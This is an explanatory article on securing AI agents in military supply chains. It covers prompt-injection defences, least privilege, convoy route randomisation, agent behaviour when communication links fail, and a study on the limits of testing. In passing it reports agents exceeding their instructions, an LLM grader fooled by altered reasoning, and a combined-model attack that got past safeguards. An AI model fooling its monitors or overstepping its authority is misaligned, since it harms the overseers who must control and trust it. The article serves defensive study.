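Most official advice includes checking where data come from. NSA recommends cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing one digit of the file changes the code. A signature ties that code to whoever issued the file. If an intruder changes 40 to 400 in a supplier's signed notice, the signature no longer matches. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want signatures on commands too. The Brazilian design by Braga and colleagues would accept instructions only from authenticated sources within the chain of command.

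A signature proves who sent a notice but not that its contents are true. An intruder who controls a supplier's computer can sign false figures, so an army depends partly on the security of companies it doesn't run. GovCIO Media's *DLA CIO* reports that Adarryl Roberts of the Defense Logistics Agency said the agency is giving priority to securing small suppliers. Its first line of defence is a contractual requirement that main contractors ensure their subcontractors meet federal security standards. This gives the agency leverage over careless suppliers, but intruders can still break into the systems of those that take care.

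Developers can also try to separate data from instructions. Marking the supplier's text as data makes an attack harder, though the model may still follow a hidden instruction. A stricter design uses two agents. The first has no tools. It reads the notice and fills in a form with a part number, a quantity and a date, and an ordinary program rejects anything else. The second agent plans deliveries and receives only the form, so a hidden sentence about delivery addresses never reaches it. A hidden instruction could then only make the first agent enter a false figure, such as 400 instead of 40, which other checks may catch.

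Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its task requires. David C recommends giving a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is handling. An agent reading an alternator supplier's email could then change that supplier's delivery date, but it couldn't change another supplier's address or release fuel. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance adds that software should check permissions at every request, because an attacker can exploit a permission that was checked only at start-up. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC again urged tight access controls in August 2026, along with human oversight and sandboxing, which means running an agent in a closed environment.

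The same joint guidance advises checking the critical parts of an agent's output against several sources. This works only if the sources are independent. Three databases that copy the same stock report will agree even if the report is false. A physical count is better, because an intruder in the network can't change what is on the shelf.

Staff cannot count everything every week, but checking a random sample is likely to detect widespread tampering. If an intruder has falsified 5 per cent of the records in a warehouse with 10,000 bins, counting 60 randomly chosen bins gives a 95 per cent chance of including at least one with a falsified record. With only five falsified records, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. Staff should therefore also count the few items whose absence would do the most harm.

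A human approver is a weaker check than a physical count of stock. She sees the same false record as the agent, so she may approve a bad order even if she has no automation bias. Monitoring the agent's behaviour can help more, because attackers usually have to refine their attempts, and David C points out that a run of failed requests to the agent's tools may reveal an attack early. He also advises that a language model may be the wrong choice where an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk. By that standard, an agent that reads outsiders' email should not also be able to release a war reserve.

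### Gen. Reed's case for random routes

At a conference in September 2026, Gen. Reed of US Transportation Command warned that enemies could use AI to manipulate algorithms and lead military logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence", according to DefenseScoop. DefenseScoop's report describes no case in which this has happened.

Reed also worried about efficiency. Supply systems built for peacetime deliver just in time, through regular processes and with little to spare, and an enemy can now use AI to study the pattern. He called this a "self-induced vulnerability". His remedy is also AI, which he said lets the command randomise routes when it faces constant ambush and degraded communications. He gave no measurements, but a small invented example shows the possible benefits and drawbacks of random routes.

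Three roads lead from a depot to a brigade, and take 4, 5 and 7 hours. The enemy has one ambush team, which can watch one road a night and knows which roads the convoys use. Each night the depot picks a road at random, with equal chances.

| Roads in use | Average trip | Chance of meeting the ambush |
|---|---|---|
| 4-hour road only | 4 hours | 100% |
| 4-hour and 5-hour roads | 4.5 hours | 50% |
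| All three | 5.3 hours | 33% |

Adding the 5-hour road halves the risk and lengthens the average trip by half an hour. Adding the 7-hour road too lengthens it by another 50 minutes but lowers the risk by only 17 percentage points. Longer trips also require more trucks to carry the same load. If the trucks spend all their working time driving, 40 trucks on three roads carry only as much as 30 on the shortest one.

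The best number of roads to use depends on how much of a convoy an ambush destroys. If the commander counts only the cargo that arrives, two roads are better than one when an ambush destroys more than a fifth of the convoy, and three are better than two only when it destroys more than about 70 per cent. A commander who also counts the drivers and trucks would switch to more roads at lower levels of loss. But if enemy drones can watch all three roads, choosing routes at random gains nothing and keeps the convoy exposed for longer.

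Units at the other end also need more stock. A battalion that burns 9,000 litres of fuel a day can manage with 27,000 if a convoy comes exactly every three days. If the gap varies between two and four days, it needs 36,000. The extra trucks and fuel are therefore best used on the stretches where attacks are likely, and efficient supply makes most sense elsewhere.

Random routes also make tampering harder to notice. Officers who are used to odd routes probably won't question an order to take the 7-hour road, as they would if convoys always took the short one. The software should log each random draw where the agent can't alter it, so that staff can confirm that the road was chosen at random and not by an intruder. An ordinary random-number program should make the draw, because a language model's choices may follow a pattern that an enemy could learn. The agent is more useful for related tasks,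 such as finding out which roads are open and rewriting the schedules.

### When the links fail

Jamming, damage or deliberate radio silence can cut an agent off from the person who approves its orders. If the agent's language model runs in a distant data centre, losing the connection also stops the agent from working, and the unit goes back to radio and paper. Running a model close to the front requires computers that armies may not have there, and Reed listed computing power "stretching from factory to foxhole" among the remaining challenges.

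Suppose the agent does run locally, at a forward fuel point that holds 60,000 litres and serves two battalions. A supply officer at division normally approves each delivery. At 18:00 jamming cuts the link to division. The agent calculates that the 1st Battalion, which is still within radio range, will run out of fuel at 10:00 the next day unless it gets 10,000 litres.

| What the agent does | Who decides about the fuel | Main advantage | Main danger |
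|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Nobody, until the link returns | No fuel goes to the wrong place | The battalion stops at 10:00 |
| Follows orders given in advance | The officer at division, before the link failed | Fuel leaves on time even if nobody is free to approve it | The orders no longer fit the situation |
| Hands over to the local commander | The captain in charge of the fuel point | She can check the facts herself | She may not know division's plans |

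Waiting is closest to the official guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, which recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. That works in an office, where a person can answer within a few hours. At the fuel point, nobody may be available, and an enemy who learns that the agent waits can stop the brigade's fuel supply just by jamming the radio.

Orders given in advance keep the fuel moving when the link fails. The officer at division might have told the agent to begin after four hours without contact, deliver up to 10,000 litres a day to each battalion, keep at least 20,000 in reserve, and stop after 48 hours. She can work out the worst case under these standing limits beforehand, with 40,000 litres leaving the fuel point. An enemy can trigger the order by jamming the link, so she should include only actions she would accept at a time the enemy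 chooses. If several fuel points draw on the same reserve, each needs its own share, or they may all commit the same fuel.

The local commander is the only one of the three options that puts a person with current information in charge. The captain can measure what is left in her tanks, ask the battalion whether it still plans to move, and notice if the request looks like a trick. But if division meant to save all 60,000 litres for an attack by the 2nd Battalion at dawn, she will give some of it away unless someone has told her. Telling her in advance helps, but it also puts the plan in the hands of more people and on more computers near the front, where an enemy may capture them.

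The agent can't give her authority she doesn't have. Her superiors must have named her beforehand and said what she may release. She still can't buy fuel from a local company unless she holds a contracting warrant.

For this unit, it is probably best for the captain to decide, with the advance orders applying only if the agent can't reach her by a set time, such as 04:00. The agent would delay purchases and any other action that can wait. It should also make sure she knows she is in charge, since a handover she hasn't acknowledged is no different from treating an hour of silence as approval.

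Losing the link also makes it impossible to withdraw a permission. If division cancels the advance orders at midnight, the agent at the fuel point keeps following them. Richard and colleagues identify this as a general problem with agents, because damage can build up before every copy of a system receives a correction. Only an expiry time can cancel a permission without a link, so the 48-hour limit matters as much as the limit on litres. The joint security guidance recommends an expiry time whenever agents delegate tasks.

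Problems can continue after the link returns. For example, division may have sent the 1st Battalion a tanker without knowing that the fuel point had already supplied the battalion. Both sides should compare what they have issued before either agent drafts another order.

### What testing can show

In their August 2026 study, Richard and colleagues asked how much confidence today's tests can justify in agents used for military command and control. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. From these practices, they identified eight assumptions that testers normally make about a system, and they argued that agents weaken all eight. The supply examples in the table are invented.

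| What testers assume | How a supply agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Two orders for 10,000 litres look alike, but one empties the reserve before an attack |
| They know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which databases and messages to read |
| The connected systems stay the same | An ally's stock system joins after the tests |
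| Repeated trials sample one stable process | A small difference in an early step leads to a different plan |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory grows while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent begins to favour fast delivery over keeping a reserve |
| Parts that work alone also work together | The forecasting agent and the transport agent assume different dates |
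| A person can supervise the system | Proposals arrive faster than an officer can read them |

Even an accurate test may be weak evidence of how an agent will behave later, because the agent can change after the test. An agent that handled 200 fuel requests correctly in June may have three months of new memories and two new data feeds by September, none of which the June test covered.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support broad claims about how such a system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims that testers might support if the methods mature. Two of these are that the agent is reliable in a defined role and setting, and that software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they happen. Three others are that testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, tell a real change in behaviour from normal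 variation, and trace a failure among several agents to its origin.

Some of the testing methods need to be tested too. Another language model can be used to grade thousands of an agent's plans, but in one experiment that the study cites, changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. An enemy who can influence what an agent writes might therefore fool the grader. Testing parts separately can also mislead. In another cited experiment, two models each produced unsafe output less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them succeeded 43 per cent of the time.

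The study relies on public documents and reasoning, with no trials of agents, and classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. It lists human supervision among the eight assumptions but does not assess it. Assessing it would require experiments with operators and a reliable measure of the agent's performance, because nobody can tell whether an officer trusts an agent too much without knowing how often the agent is right. When a defence ministry promises both rigorous testing and human oversight, the study therefore helps readers judge only the testing.

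Testers can check the claim that the fuel agent cannot release more than 10,000 litres per battalion per week without an authorised officer's approval. An ordinary program enforces the limit, so testers can read its code and try to get past it with split orders, hidden instructions and sudden restarts. If 3,000 varied attempts all fail, the success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1 in 1,000. The testers also have to confirm that the agent has no other way to release fuel, and repeat that check whenever someone gives it a new tool.

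Testers can't establish that no enemy can deceive the agent. They can try every trick they know, but nobody has a complete list, and an enemy will look for one that isn't on it. An agent can also go wrong without being deceived. Developers reported in 2026 that some agents had exceeded their instructions, and NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) now covers this kind of incident.

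Testing can continue after the agent enters service. In one method from the study, staff keep a frozen copy of the agent from when it passed its tests and regularly give both versions the same sample of real requests. If the frozen copy would send 10,000 litres and the working agent sends 25,000, something in the working agent's memory or data has changed its behaviour, and staff can investigate. The comparison won't reveal a false stock report that affects both versions equally. The weekly limit still applies in that case, because it doesn't depend on how the agent assesses the report.
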